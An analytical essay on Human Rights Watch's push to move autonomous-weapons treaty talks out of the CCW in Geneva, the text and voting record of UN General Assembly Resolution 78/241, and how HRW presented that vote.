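# Human Rights Watch and the first UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons (Resolution 78/241)

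## Why Human Rights Watch wanted the talks moved out of Geneva before the 2023 vote

On 22 December 2023 the United Nations General Assembly adopted Resolution 78/241, its first on lethal autonomous weapons systems, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. In *Killer Robots*, a press release of 3 January 2024, Human Rights Watch urged the states that had voted in favour to promote negotiations on a treaty to ban and regulate these weapons. By then, governments had discussed the subject in Geneva for almost ten years under a rule that lets any one of them block a proposal, which no single state can do in the General Assembly.

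### The weapons and the two forums

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them based on sensor data rather than human input. UN documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Campaigners call them "killer robots", which is a little misleading. When the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013) introduced itself to the press, the roboticist Noel Sharkey said he meant "computer-directed weapons systems" that find and attack targets after launch, not self-willed machines like those in the Terminator films. As Human Rights Watch acknowledges, some autonomous weapons have existed for years, but only certain types, used for limited periods and in limited areas and settings.

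Treaty supporters worry that systems could outgrow those limits and operate without meaningful human control. Control is meaningful, in their view, only if a person actually understands and decides on the use of force. An operator who has two seconds to approve each target on a screen, and no way to check it, would have only formal control.

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which had 126 states parties in July 2023. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes it as a framework treaty with general provisions. The prohibitions are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Any party may propose another protocol. The parties began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, and since 2017 they have done so in a Group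 of Governmental Experts (GGE). The GGE can negotiate a protocol only if the parties give it a mandate, and the main occasion for that is the Review Conference, held every five years.

The CCW's parties take decisions by consensus, which a 2005 UN legal opinion defines as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". Any state can therefore block a proposal by objecting to it. In March 2022 Russia refused to adopt the agenda of a five-day GGE meeting, saying that sanctions imposed after its invasion of Ukraine kept its delegates from travelling to Geneva. The delegates at the meeting spent two days on procedure and the other three in closed informal sessions.

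All 193 UN members can vote in the General Assembly, including those that never joined the CCW, and a majority can pass a resolution even if other states object. A resolution of this kind is a recommendation and does not oblige any state to act. However, the Assembly can use one to request reports, put a subject on its agenda, or convene a conference to negotiate a treaty, which then binds the states that join it.

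### From the first campaign to the 2021 Review Conference

Human Rights Watch, a non-governmental organisation (NGO) based in New York, had worked on disarmament before it took up autonomous weapons. Its Arms Division had led the effort for the CCW's 1995 ban on blinding lasers and had been prominent in the campaigns for the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. (Cluster munitions scatter many small bomblets over a wide area, and some explode only later, when civilians find them.) On 19 October 2012, representatives of seven NGOs met in New York and founded the coalition now called Stop Killer Robots.

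A month later Human Rights Watch (2012) released *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. *Losing Humanity* argued that fully autonomous weapons would lack the human qualities that restrain people from killing civilians, and that courts would struggle to hold anyone accountable for what such weapons did. The coalition launched publicly in London on 23 April 2013, with Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch as its first coordinator.

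At the launch, Human Rights Watch (2013) wanted a "preemptive and comprehensive ban on fully autonomous weapons". By 2022 it wanted a ban on systems that by their nature lack meaningful human control, a ban on systems that target people, and rules to keep all other autonomous weapons under meaningful human control.

The Sixth Review Conference, held from 13 to 17 December 2021, could have given the GGE a mandate to negotiate. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than 100 mostly developing states, told the conference there was an "urgent need" for a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol. The United States proposed that the parties spend two years considering a voluntary code of conduct, and Portugal suggested a compendium of how existing law applies. The parties agreed only that the GGE should "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", and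 gave it ten days in 2022 to do so.

Human Rights Watch (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible. Its arms director, Steve Goose, concluded that countries "need to pursue a different avenue", and the organisation pointed to the independent processes that had produced the bans on mines and cluster munitions. This call came later than in those campaigns. According to World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots' Has Just Been Cleared*, the campaigns against mines and cluster munitions had each left the CCW after one failed Review Conference, while the campaign on autonomous weapons had stayed through two.

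Human Rights Watch claimed that a majority of the conference wanted a treaty. It could name 40 countries that had called for new law, including China, which wanted a ban on use only. They form a majority only if one also counts the states that spoke through the Non-Aligned Movement and regional groups. Endorsing a group statement is easier for a government than sending a negotiator with instructions to agree. General statements of concern are even weaker evidence of support for a treaty. In CQ Researcher's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Human Rights Watch counted 70 countries that had acknowledged "serious concerns" about autonomy in weapons that October, including the United States, which opposed a binding protocol.

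### The argument of *An Agenda for Action*

*An Agenda for Action*, a 40-page report that Human Rights Watch produced with the Harvard clinic and published in November 2022, sets out the organisation's full case for leaving Geneva. It identifies four faults in the CCW.

One reason was that the parties shared no common purpose. By July 2022 most participants in the GGE supported some version of the two-track approach, which bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the others. Eight states, including Argentina and the Philippines, had proposed a draft protocol, and seven European states had circulated a paper along similar lines. A few military powers preferred manuals or codes of good practice, and Russia opposed any new rules. States also disagreed about whether the weapons were desirable. Russia argued that autonomous weapons had the advantage of never panicking, and Cuba replied that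 the human tendency to panic might be a good thing. Human Rights Watch saw no prospect of a treaty from talks in which some participants were promoting the weapons.

Human Rights Watch considers consensus the main difficulty and argues that it protects powerful states, even though every party has the same right to object. A small state that blocks a decision may alienate an ally it depends on, while Russia or the United States can block one without much hesitation.

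The remaining faults are the absence of deadlines and threats to inclusivity. In July 2022 the parties could not agree whether the GGE should meet for 20 days the following year, as Germany proposed, or for 10. At the same session Russia and India tried to stop NGOs from commenting on the draft report. These two faults matter less than the others. The missing deadline is mostly a consequence of the first two faults, since a government that does not want a treaty will not want a date for one either. The attempt to silence the NGOs failed when the chair ruled that they could speak, and the United States was one of the states that defended them.

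The 1995 ban on blinding lasers complicates the case for moving the talks. The CCW's parties adopted it by consensus, before anyone had used such lasers in war, after a campaign led by Human Rights Watch. No powerful state had a reason to object, probably because armed forces saw little use for a weapon that blinds. Some powerful states clearly do want autonomous weapons, so a ban on those is harder to reach by consensus.

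*An Agenda for Action* compares two ways to move the talks out of Geneva. Willing states can run their own process outside the UN, as they did for mines and cluster munitions, or the General Assembly can convene negotiations, as it did for the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons.

| Treaty | Talks that had stalled | Who started the new process | Time from start to adoption | States parties, October 2022 |
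|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | CCW | Canada | 11 months | 164 |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | CCW | Norway | 15 months | 110 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | UN General Assembly | 7 months | 68 |

The mine ban was the model for negotiating outside the CCW. In May 1996 the CCW's parties adopted an amended protocol that restricted mines without banning them. That October, 75 states that favoured a ban met in Ottawa, and Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return by the end of 1997 to sign a treaty banning mines. A core group of states led the work through a series of preparatory conferences. States could take full part in the final negotiations, in Oslo in September 1997, only if they signed a declaration committing them to conclude a treaty that year, though others could observe.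 In December, 121 states signed the treaty.

Norway followed the same method for cluster munitions. It announced its process on the last day of the CCW's Third Review Conference in 2006, after several states had rejected a proposal to negotiate. In February 2007, 46 states endorsed the goal of a treaty by the end of 2008. The core group wrote the drafts itself and did not follow the UN practice of printing every rival option in brackets, which tends to keep the weakest options under consideration. The 107 states at the final conference in Dublin adopted the convention in May 2008.

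States negotiated the treaty banning nuclear weapons through the General Assembly. After a review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement in 2015, the Assembly set up a working group, which recommended a legally binding instrument. In December 2016 the Assembly convened a conference to negotiate a prohibition. The conference met for one week in March 2017 and three weeks that summer, without the nuclear-armed states.

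All three negotiations allowed a two-thirds majority to decide matters of substance. Only the nuclear conference needed to use this rule, because the Netherlands opposed the final text. Human Rights Watch argues that the possibility of a vote made states more willing to compromise in the other two, which is plausible. But the declarations that states had to sign beforehand probably mattered at least as much, because they kept determined opponents out of the decision. Talks convened by the General Assembly require no such declaration. The convening resolution sets out their purpose, and any UN member may attend. Russia could take part, argue over every article and vote against the result, though it could not veto it.

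Human Rights Watch concedes that the Assembly's route has a second drawback. At the nuclear conference, NGOs and even the International Committee of the Red Cross had to stay outside the closed meetings where negotiators finished the text. Human Rights Watch still did not choose between the two routes. It asked for a common purpose, voting, a deadline and broad participation, and put the same four points directly to the CCW's parties.

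### A treaty without the military powers

Human Rights Watch anticipated objections from governments that want a treaty but hesitate to leave Geneva. Some worried that leaving would look like bad faith. Human Rights Watch replied that work in the CCW could continue alongside talks elsewhere, and that the CCW's parties had called it only "an appropriate framework" in 2019. Others doubted the legitimacy of a treaty made outside the UN. In response, Human Rights Watch compared the membership of two such treaties with that of the CCW, but the figures only partly support its case. The Mine Ban Treaty has far more parties than the CCW, while the Convention on Cluster Munitions has fewer.

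The main objection, which is harder to answer, is that a treaty binds only the states that join it. If the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel stay out, the ban will apply chiefly to countries that were not going to build the most advanced autonomous weapons anyway. The CCW has its faults, but the major military powers take part in it.

*An Agenda for Action* replies, first, that some makers and users do join. More than half of the states that stockpiled cluster munitions took part in Norway's process, as did two-thirds of the producers and users. Second, it argues that a treaty can stigmatise a weapon and so change the behaviour of states that never sign. According to Human Rights Watch, many of the 47 non-member states with stocks of cluster munitions were phasing them out. *Crunch Time on Killer Robots*, a December 2021 paper by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard Law School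 International Human Rights Clinic, added that the United States had launched only one cluster munition strike since the adoption of the cluster munition treaty, which it had refused to join.

That second argument was stronger in 2022 than it is now. The United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Stigma against a weapon seems to work best when states feel safe enough to do without it. The clinic has since published *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide to campaigning "in challenging times".

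Even at full strength, it would apply only partly to autonomous weapons. Inspectors can count and destroy mines, and a bomblet in a field shows what kind of weapon left it there. But autonomy is a function, so the same drone may wait for a person's approval on one mission and attack without it on the next, and the wreckage will often look identical. IFSH's *How (not) to stop the killer robots* summarises research by Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, who argue for similar reasons that states cannot ban autonomous weapons as a category. They instead support a duty to keep meaningful human control over targeting. Human Rights Watch's later demands partly meet this position, since they combine regulation with the two bans. But outsiders will find it much harder to shame a government for breaking a duty of control than for dropping a banned bomb.

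The military stakes differ too. Armies could manage without mines and cluster munitions, or thought they could, but the leading powers are investing heavily in autonomy because they expect it to matter in future wars. The nuclear treaty is the closest precedent in that respect, and it is the least encouraging of the three because no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

The case for moving the talks is therefore narrower than the one Human Rights Watch made, but still good. An independent or Assembly-led process could very likely produce a treaty, set a standard for the many middle-sized states that buy or build such weapons, and give campaigners a text to cite when pressing other states. It would probably not restrain Russia or the United States for a long time, but the CCW was not going to restrain them either. When the Seventh Review Conference met in November 2026, Russia would not accept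 even the word "negotiate" in the final report (Løvold 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*).

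## What Resolution 78/241 says and how states voted

On 11 October 2023, Austria submitted draft resolution L.56 to the First Committee, where all UN members vote on disarmament drafts before the full Assembly does. The draft became Resolution 78/241. Human Rights Watch had wanted treaty negotiations, but the draft asked only for a report and a place on the agenda.

### The text

The UN General Assembly's resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), is two pages long. Nine preamble paragraphs give the Assembly's reasons, and four operative paragraphs contain its requests and decisions.

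In the preamble, the Assembly affirms that international law applies to autonomous weapons systems, in particular the UN Charter, human rights law and international humanitarian law (the law governing conduct in war). It also expresses concern that these weapons could set off an arms race, lower the threshold for conflict, and spread, including to non-state actors such as armed groups.

Other parts of the preamble suit governments that want no new rules. The Assembly recognises that new technologies "hold great promise" and could "help to better protect civilians in conflict in certain circumstances". It also welcomes the GGE's "ongoing and valuable work" and underlines the "significant progress" in the group's discussions.

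The preamble also mentions a Human Rights Council resolution on military technology, four international conferences held in 2023, the contributions of civil society and the Red Cross, and the efforts of the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. It is vague about what Guterres wanted. On 5 October, he and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross urged governments to finish negotiating a treaty by 2026, as Computer Weekly reported in *UN disarmament body calls for global action on autonomous weapons*. The draft Austria submitted six days later did not include the call for a treaty or the 2026 deadline.

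In the four operative paragraphs, the Assembly:

1. stresses the "urgent need" to address the concerns that autonomous weapons raise, "in particular through" the GGE, and to keep improving its understanding of the issues;
2. asks the Secretary-General to collect the views of states, including their views on the role of humans in the use of force, and to report on them at the next session;
3. asks him to invite views from international and regional organisations, the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry, and to print them in an annex;
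4. puts an item called "Lethal autonomous weapons systems" on the provisional agenda of the next session, which would open in September 2024.

The resolution does not call for a treaty or open negotiations. It sets no deadline, does not define autonomous weapons, and does not ask states to stop developing or using them. The phrase "meaningful human control" does not appear, and the word "treaty" appears only in a footnote that cites the UN Treaty Series for the CCW. The UK branch of Stop Killer Robots acknowledged in a blog post, quoted by Computer Weekly, that the text did not call for negotiations, but considered the resolution a "significant step forward".

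The resolution gave states a second forum for discussing autonomous weapons. The report would let the more than 60 UN members outside the CCW put their views on record, and the agenda item would give treaty supporters an obvious opening for a stronger resolution a year later.

The phrase "in particular through" looks like a compromise, since it makes the GGE the main forum but not the only one. Austria seems to have stressed the GGE to win over doubters. In the verbatim record of the vote, the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), the Turkish delegate welcomed amendments that emphasised the CCW's role, and the Polish delegate called it "crucial" to keep language tying the subject to the GGE. Poland voted for the draft, but Türkiye abstained because it still saw a risk of a competing process.

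### The committee vote of 1 November 2023

The First Committee approved the draft by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained.

Before that, the committee voted separately on eleven of the thirteen paragraphs. Delegations can request such votes to show which passages they dislike, even when the draft as a whole is certain to pass. No delegation requested a vote on the other two paragraphs, one on the promise of new technology and the other in praise of the GGE.

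The Assembly repeated all eleven votes in December. The totals below come from *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2023*, a record kept by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows UN votes. Each entry gives the votes in favour, votes against and abstentions.

| Subject of the paragraph | First Committee | General Assembly | Voted against in the committee |
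|---|---|---|---|
| International law applies | 148–1–12 | 139–1–12 | India |
| Arms race and other risks | 149–1–13 | 137–1–14 | India |
| Human Rights Council resolution | 148–5–8 | 137–5–9 | Belarus, India, Mali, North Korea, Russia |
| Conferences held in 2023 | 147–4–11 | 136–4–12 | Belarus, Mali, North Korea, Russia |
| Urgent need, "in particular through" the GGE | 154–0–12 | 140–0–13 | None |
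| Secretary-General's report on states' views | 150–0–16 | 139–0–14 | None |
| Views of organisations, scientists and industry | 152–3–9 | 139–3–10 | Belarus, Mali, Russia |
| Item on the next agenda | 154–3–9 | 140–3–10 | Belarus, Mali, Russia |
| Whole text | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |

Human rights drew more opposition than any other subject in the text. The paragraph on the subject only noted that the Human Rights Council had adopted a resolution by consensus in 2022 on the human rights implications of new military technology. Five states voted against the paragraph. Russia complained of an "undue focus" on human rights and ethics, and Iran, which abstained, thought human rights did not belong in any First Committee text.

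No state voted against the paragraph that names the GGE, but twelve abstained: Belarus, China, India, Iran, Israel, Mali, Niger, North Korea, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Türkiye. The abstentions of China, India, Israel, Russia and Türkiye are a little odd, because all five told the committee that the CCW was the right forum, and this was the only operative paragraph that pointed states towards it. They probably disliked "in particular", which leaves room for other forums, or the broad term "autonomous weapons systems", which several of them objected to. The paragraph is the clearest statement of what the 154 states in favour had agreed on, that the matter was urgent and that the GGE should take the lead.

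No state voted against requesting the Secretary-General's report either, but 16 abstained, including South Africa, Congo, Lesotho and Namibia. South Africa's delegate expected the report to be expensive and pointed out that the CCW's parties had already made their views known. All four states then voted for the whole draft.

Russia also abstained on the report but voted against inviting outside contributions and against the agenda item. Unlike a single report, an agenda item would bring the subject back to New York, which Russia wanted to prevent.

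### The reasons states gave

Seventeen states explained their votes. According to the UN General Assembly's record, Russia considered the GGE the "only and best forum" and accused the sponsors of trying to undermine it by moving the discussion to the United Nations. It argued that international law already covers these weapons fully and needs no update, and it opposed both a treaty and a moratorium. The Russian delegate also called the draft one-sided, arguing that autonomous weapons can make fewer errors than human operators. He exaggerated the imbalance, since the preamble does mention possible benefits for civilians. His suspicion about the forum was better founded, because the text defers to the GGE but also starts a discussion outside the GGE's control.

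India wanted the CCW to settle definitions before the debate widened, and it thought parallel processes would duplicate effort. It also objected to concepts that states had not agreed on, such as "regional stability", which would explain why it alone voted against the paragraph on risks. India's vote against the paragraph on international law is harder to explain, and its delegate did not address it directly. Belarus, Mali and Niger gave no reasons for their votes.

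Among the abstainers, Iran complained that the draft did not clearly define lethal autonomous weapons. It also refused to endorse a conference that, it said, had deliberately excluded some states. China and Israel objected that the text switches between "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and "autonomous weapons systems". The shorter term could also cover weapons that disable vehicles or injure people without killing them. Israel warned that broadening the debate this way would slow the talks, and it agreed with Russia that existing law was enough.

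China's position was closer to that of the treaty supporters than its abstention suggests. Its delegate said China supported negotiating a legally binding instrument to ban fully autonomous weapons "when the conditions are right", once states had agreed on what such weapons are. That condition could postpone negotiations indefinitely. But the United States, which voted yes, was no more willing than China to negotiate a treaty. Its delegate told the committee that "the time is not right" to begin.

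The United States supported the draft because the Secretary-General's report might help the GGE. It rejected any "parallel process" and anything else that would weaken the GGE's central role. It preferred the draft articles it had submitted to the GGE in March 2023 with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. These articles would clarify how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. The American delegate said that states had to clarify this before they could responsibly negotiate a treaty.

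All seven sponsors of the articles voted for Austria's draft. Australia repeated the American position almost point by point. Japan, Poland and South Korea also wanted the discussion to stay in the GGE, and the South Korean delegate added that an "arbitrary deadline" would not help.

Some other states that voted yes did want binding rules. Argentina pointed to its earlier proposal for a CCW protocol, and Pakistan also wanted a protocol with prohibitions and regulations. Both hoped for a treaty from the forum that Human Rights Watch had given up on. Brazil, which had chaired the GGE in 2022 and 2023, thought the group could benefit from fresh views from a wider audience, but wanted to wait for the CCW's meeting later that month before deciding on the next step.

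Egypt was the most critical of the Geneva talks. Its delegate said that the GGE had produced no tangible results because some states believed they could keep "absolute dominance" in the technology. He supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons and regulation of other military uses of AI, and wanted the work done under UN auspices. The UN press office took its headline for the day from his warning about algorithms that decide to kill (United Nations, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2023). His concrete suggestion, that the UN Disarmament Commission take up the subject, was modest because the Commission only makes recommendations. Indonesia also welcomed a dialogue that would include states outside the CCW.

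None of the seventeen asked the Assembly to convene treaty negotiations. This should not count for too much, because states often explain a vote to record their reservations, and the chair does not let a draft's main sponsor explain its vote. Some of the 153 yes voters who said nothing surely wanted a treaty, and a few may have wanted one outside the CCW, but we cannot tell how many from their votes alone.

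### The Assembly vote of 22 December 2023

The full Assembly adopted the resolution by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The roll call lists another 26 members as not voting.

- **Against:** Belarus, India, Mali and Russia.
- **Abstaining:** China, Iran, Israel, Madagascar, Niger, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, South Sudan, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

The resolution received 12 fewer yes votes than it had seven weeks earlier, and 10 more states did not vote than in the earlier vote. Only three states that voted both times changed their position. Niger moved from no to abstention, and Madagascar and South Sudan moved from yes to abstention. Neither Madagascar nor South Sudan had spoken on the draft in November.

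Most of the drop came from absences. Thirteen states that had voted yes in the committee did not vote in the Assembly: the Bahamas, Belize, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eswatini, Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Malawi, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Samoa, Sierra Leone and Timor-Leste. Gambia, Grenada and Seychelles, which had not voted in November, voted yes in the Assembly and offset three of those losses. If the thirteen had voted as they did in the committee, there would have been 165 yes votes.

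The late date of the vote probably kept some states away. The Assembly voted on most First Committee drafts earlier in December but postponed six because of their effect on the budget, according to the United Nations. L.56 had a budget statement and was almost certainly one of the six. Other drafts with separate budget statements also lost yes votes between the committee and the Assembly. According to Reaching Critical Will, a resolution on verifying nuclear disarmament fell from 175 to 167, and one on help for countries affected by nuclear testing fell from 171 to 161. The annual resolution on the Mine Ban Treaty, which had no such statement, rose from 161 to 170. Governments are unlikely to have lost interest in autonomous weapons and nuclear verification at the same time.

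The 152 yes votes came from 91% of the 167 states that voted or abstained, close to the 93% in the committee. As a share of the UN's 193 members, yes votes fell from 85% in the committee to 79%.

Austria did not need the sceptics' votes to pass the resolution. If all seven sponsors of the draft articles had voted no, it would still have passed by 145 votes to 11. But it would have lost the support of the United States. Of the four governments Human Rights Watch had blamed for the failure of 2021, only the United States voted yes. Russia and India voted against, and Israel abstained.

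## How Human Rights Watch presented the vote

Human Rights Watch issued a press release on 3 January 2024, twelve days after the Assembly vote. It described the Assembly's decision accurately. It gave the vote totals, named every state that voted no or abstained, and explained that the Assembly had requested a report and added an item to its next agenda. It did not claim that the Assembly had called for a treaty. However, there are problems with what it inferred from the vote and what it left out.

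### Mary Wareham's reading of the resolution

Mary Wareham, by then the organisation's arms advocacy director, argued that the resolution's wide support showed that "governments are prepared to take action". In the same sentence she urged them to move forward on a new treaty "without delay". Combining governments' willingness to act with her own call for a treaty could easily mislead a reader into thinking that 152 governments had voted for one.

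According to Wareham, the resolution stresses that states urgently need to tackle the dangers of "removing human control from the use of force". The paragraph she was paraphrasing is milder. The UN General Assembly wrote of "challenges and concerns", which it wanted states to address "in particular through" the GGE, a phrase Wareham left out. It did not mention removing human control. The closest it came was a request for views on "the role of humans in the use of force".

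Human Rights Watch did not name the GGE in its release, although the Assembly had praised the group's work. JURIST's short news item about the release, *HRW calls for international treaty to ban ‘killer robots’*, reported that praise.

The omission matters because the wording on the GGE probably helped make the majority so large. According to the UN General Assembly's record of the committee vote, Poland, the United States and Australia voted yes but wanted the talks to stay in the GGE. A draft that opened treaty negotiations would have lost some of these votes. The size of the majority is therefore weak evidence that governments wanted to go further.

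Human Rights Watch counted more than 100 countries in favour of a treaty, so roughly 50 of the yes votes came from countries outside that count. The list of co-sponsors is probably a better guide to enthusiasm than the vote. Austria had 42 co-sponsors, but they did not include France or any of the seven states behind the rival draft articles on existing law.

### The case for the General Assembly

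Human Rights Watch called the Assembly an "inclusive and accessible forum" in which any UN member can contribute. It said states could also use the Assembly to discuss concerns they had overlooked in earlier talks: ethics, human rights law, proliferation, and effects on global and regional stability, including the risks of an arms race and a lower threshold for war.

The claim about inclusiveness is well supported. According to the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2023), about 90 of the convention's parties took part in its annual meeting that November, whereas 167 states voted or abstained in the Assembly in December. No member of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) appears in the Geneva list of participants, but five co-sponsored Austria's resolution.

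The claim about overlooked subjects is only partly right. In November 2023 the CCW's parties told the GGE to bring in legal, military and technological expertise, while the Assembly also asked for humanitarian and ethical perspectives. But Brazil, which had chaired the GGE, told the First Committee that the group had kept ethics in mind and that observer states, the Red Cross and NGOs took an active part in its work. The disagreement over human rights had divided the First Committee too, so moving the talks would not settle it.

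Brazil had described an open process, but two weeks later Russia objected to observers participating in the CCW's annual meeting, according to Varella and Acheson (2023) in *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes*. After a full day of debate, the parties still could not confirm their rules of procedure, so they held the whole meeting informally. Observers had to leave when the parties discussed the draft report, and the parties negotiated the GGE's new mandate in private. Some of those talks ran so late that the UN's energy-saving system reportedly turned off the lights.

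Human Rights Watch was one of the NGOs at that meeting. It did not mention the episode in January, although the episode would have supported its case for the Assembly better than the general remarks about inclusiveness did.

### Blockers and investors

According to the release, the Geneva talks had "failed to deliver a substantive outcome" since 2014, mainly because a "handful of major military powers" had used the consensus rule to block proposals for treaty negotiations.

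Human Rights Watch did not name these powers in the release, but its staff named them elsewhere. In a March 2023 article for Just Security, *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, Wareham and her colleague Bonnie Docherty listed India, Russia and the United States as the main states resisting a treaty. In January 2024 the organisation's France director signed a joint appeal that named only Russia and India. The United States still opposed treaty negotiations, but it had voted for the resolution in between, and leaving it out may have been tactful.

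The verdict on the talks was also harsher than what Human Rights Watch's staff wrote elsewhere. Docherty and Wareham had credited the CCW with one substantive agreement, the guiding principles of 2019. The signatories of the January appeal accepted that the talks had "advanced common understandings" of the dangers and of the limits needed. The talks had produced no substantive outcome if that means binding rules.

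Treaty supporters could not outvote Russia in Geneva because decisions there required consensus. But Australia and the United States thought it was too early to negotiate, and they would have held that view even in a forum that decided by vote.

Human Rights Watch then turned to money. Of the states that voted no or abstained, it said, five were investing heavily in military AI to develop autonomous weapons: China, India, Iran, Israel and Türkiye. The *Just Security* article had named ten heavy investors, and their votes in December split as follows:

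| Vote on Resolution 78/241 | Heavy investors named in March 2023 | Named again in January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Australia, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | None |
| No | India, Russia | India |
| Abstained | China, Iran, Israel, Türkiye | All four |

The sentence in the release leaves out the four yes voters because it covers only states that withheld support. It is correct but rather misleading, since it suggests that heavy investors opposed the resolution when four of the ten voted for it. Russia's absence is harder to explain, because Russia voted no and Docherty and Wareham had put it on their list ten months earlier. The omission may have been an oversight.

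### The evidence of momentum

Human Rights Watch pointed out that many governments and international organisations had restated their support for a treaty during 2023. Its total of more than 100 countries was close to other counts from those months, such as CARICOM's (2023) figure of over 90 in September. The release also cited two regional declarations and an appeal by the heads of the UN and the Red Cross, and contrasted them with the mandate that the CCW's parties agreed in November.

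| Text, 2023 | Who agreed to it | What it asks for | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belén Communiqué, February | 33 Latin American and Caribbean states | Urgent negotiation of a treaty | The CCW and "other multilateral fora" |
| CARICOM declaration, September | 15 Caribbean states | Urgent pursuit of a treaty | Encourages work in the General Assembly |
| Joint appeal, October | António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric | A treaty by 2026 | None named |
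| GGE mandate, November | CCW parties, by consensus | "Elements of an instrument" | The GGE |

The Belén Communiqué came out of a conference in Costa Rica, the first regional meeting of governments on autonomous weapons. It was valuable to campaigners partly because it brought in Caribbean states that were not parties to the CCW, as Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* noted. The communiqué left its signatories free to seek a treaty within the CCW. At the CCW's November meeting, Costa Rica spoke for the signatories that were parties to the convention and described a CCW protocol as one way to get a treaty.

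The CARICOM declaration fits Human Rights Watch's position better than the release suggests. Human Rights Watch described it only as a declaration "on the human impacts of autonomous weapons", but the Caribbean governments also called for a treaty and raised concerns about gangs, policing and border security, which had received little attention in talks about war. They also encouraged work in the General Assembly, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* (2023). The declaration carries less weight as independent evidence because Stop Killer Robots was a partner in organising the conference and because Caribbean states had already joined the Belén Communiqué. The two declarations therefore do not add up to 48 different countries.

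Human Rights Watch's account of the vote left out two initiatives that did not involve a treaty or any other new law. In February 2023 the United States proposed a non-binding declaration on the responsible military use of AI. The same day, the Netherlands issued a "call to action" at a summit it had organised with South Korea, and by its own count 57 countries endorsed it. The Assembly acknowledged the Dutch summit in Resolution 78/241, alongside the conferences in Costa Rica and Trinidad. Wareham knew both initiatives well, because she and Docherty had criticised them in March as a way for governments to look busy.

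The joint appeal of 5 October had the most prominent backers. Guterres had first proposed the 2026 date in July, and Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), joined him in the appeal. Neither can commit a government to anything, and on 25 August 2026 they were still asking for negotiations to "begin now", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

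Treaty supporters agreed more closely on what a treaty should contain than on where to negotiate it. According to Human Rights Watch, most of them shared its call to ban autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control or that target people, and to regulate the rest. Under such a treaty, a drone that targets people by their body heat would be illegal, while a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles could stay in service under strict conditions.

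The Caribbean governments proposed almost the same two prohibitions. In ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President*, Guterres and Spoljaric emphasized predictability more and proposed prohibiting weapons whose effects nobody can foresee, such as those controlled by machine learning. For other autonomous weapons, they suggested limits on targets, the force used, and where, when and for how long the weapons operate. People would also have to be able to supervise these weapons and switch them off in time.

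The GGE's new mandate was much weaker. The group was to work by consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". That instrument could be a treaty or a voluntary code, so Human Rights Watch was right that the mandate did not oblige states to negotiate a protocol.

The wording was still a small advance on the 2022 mandate, which referred only to "possible measures". The parties also asked the GGE to finish its work "preferably before the end of 2025" and to report to the Seventh Review Conference, which gave the talks a loose deadline for the first time. Human Rights Watch mentioned neither change. Varella and Acheson, who followed the meeting for Reaching Critical Will, thought the wording gave only "an illusion of moving closer to negotiations", but conceded that the GGE could help states agree on what a treaty should contain.

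### How the wider campaign described the vote

Human Rights Watch does not seem to have published a separate statement on the First Committee's vote of 1 November. On 6 October, five days before Austria submitted the draft, Human Rights Watch (2023) had already written that the planned resolution "could serve as a vital step toward an international treaty". In January it repeated, with few changes, its October passage on the Assembly as an inclusive forum, so its January argument did not depend much on how states voted or explained their votes.

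After the committee vote, Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) called the resolution a step forward but added that it "does not go far enough to call for negotiations". Human Rights Watch made no such admission in January. The admission did not weaken the coalition's message, since it also argued that the vote showed a desire for progress towards new law. Like Human Rights Watch, though, it quoted the paragraph on urgency and stopped just before the words about the GGE.

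Human Rights Watch's presentation of the vote is reasonably defensible. A campaigning organisation's press release need not be neutral, and a large vote is a good moment to ask for the next step. The Assembly had reached its nuclear weapons treaty in stages, starting with a working group. No state had voted against the paragraph on urgency, and Wareham could fairly argue that governments which call a problem urgent should act on it.

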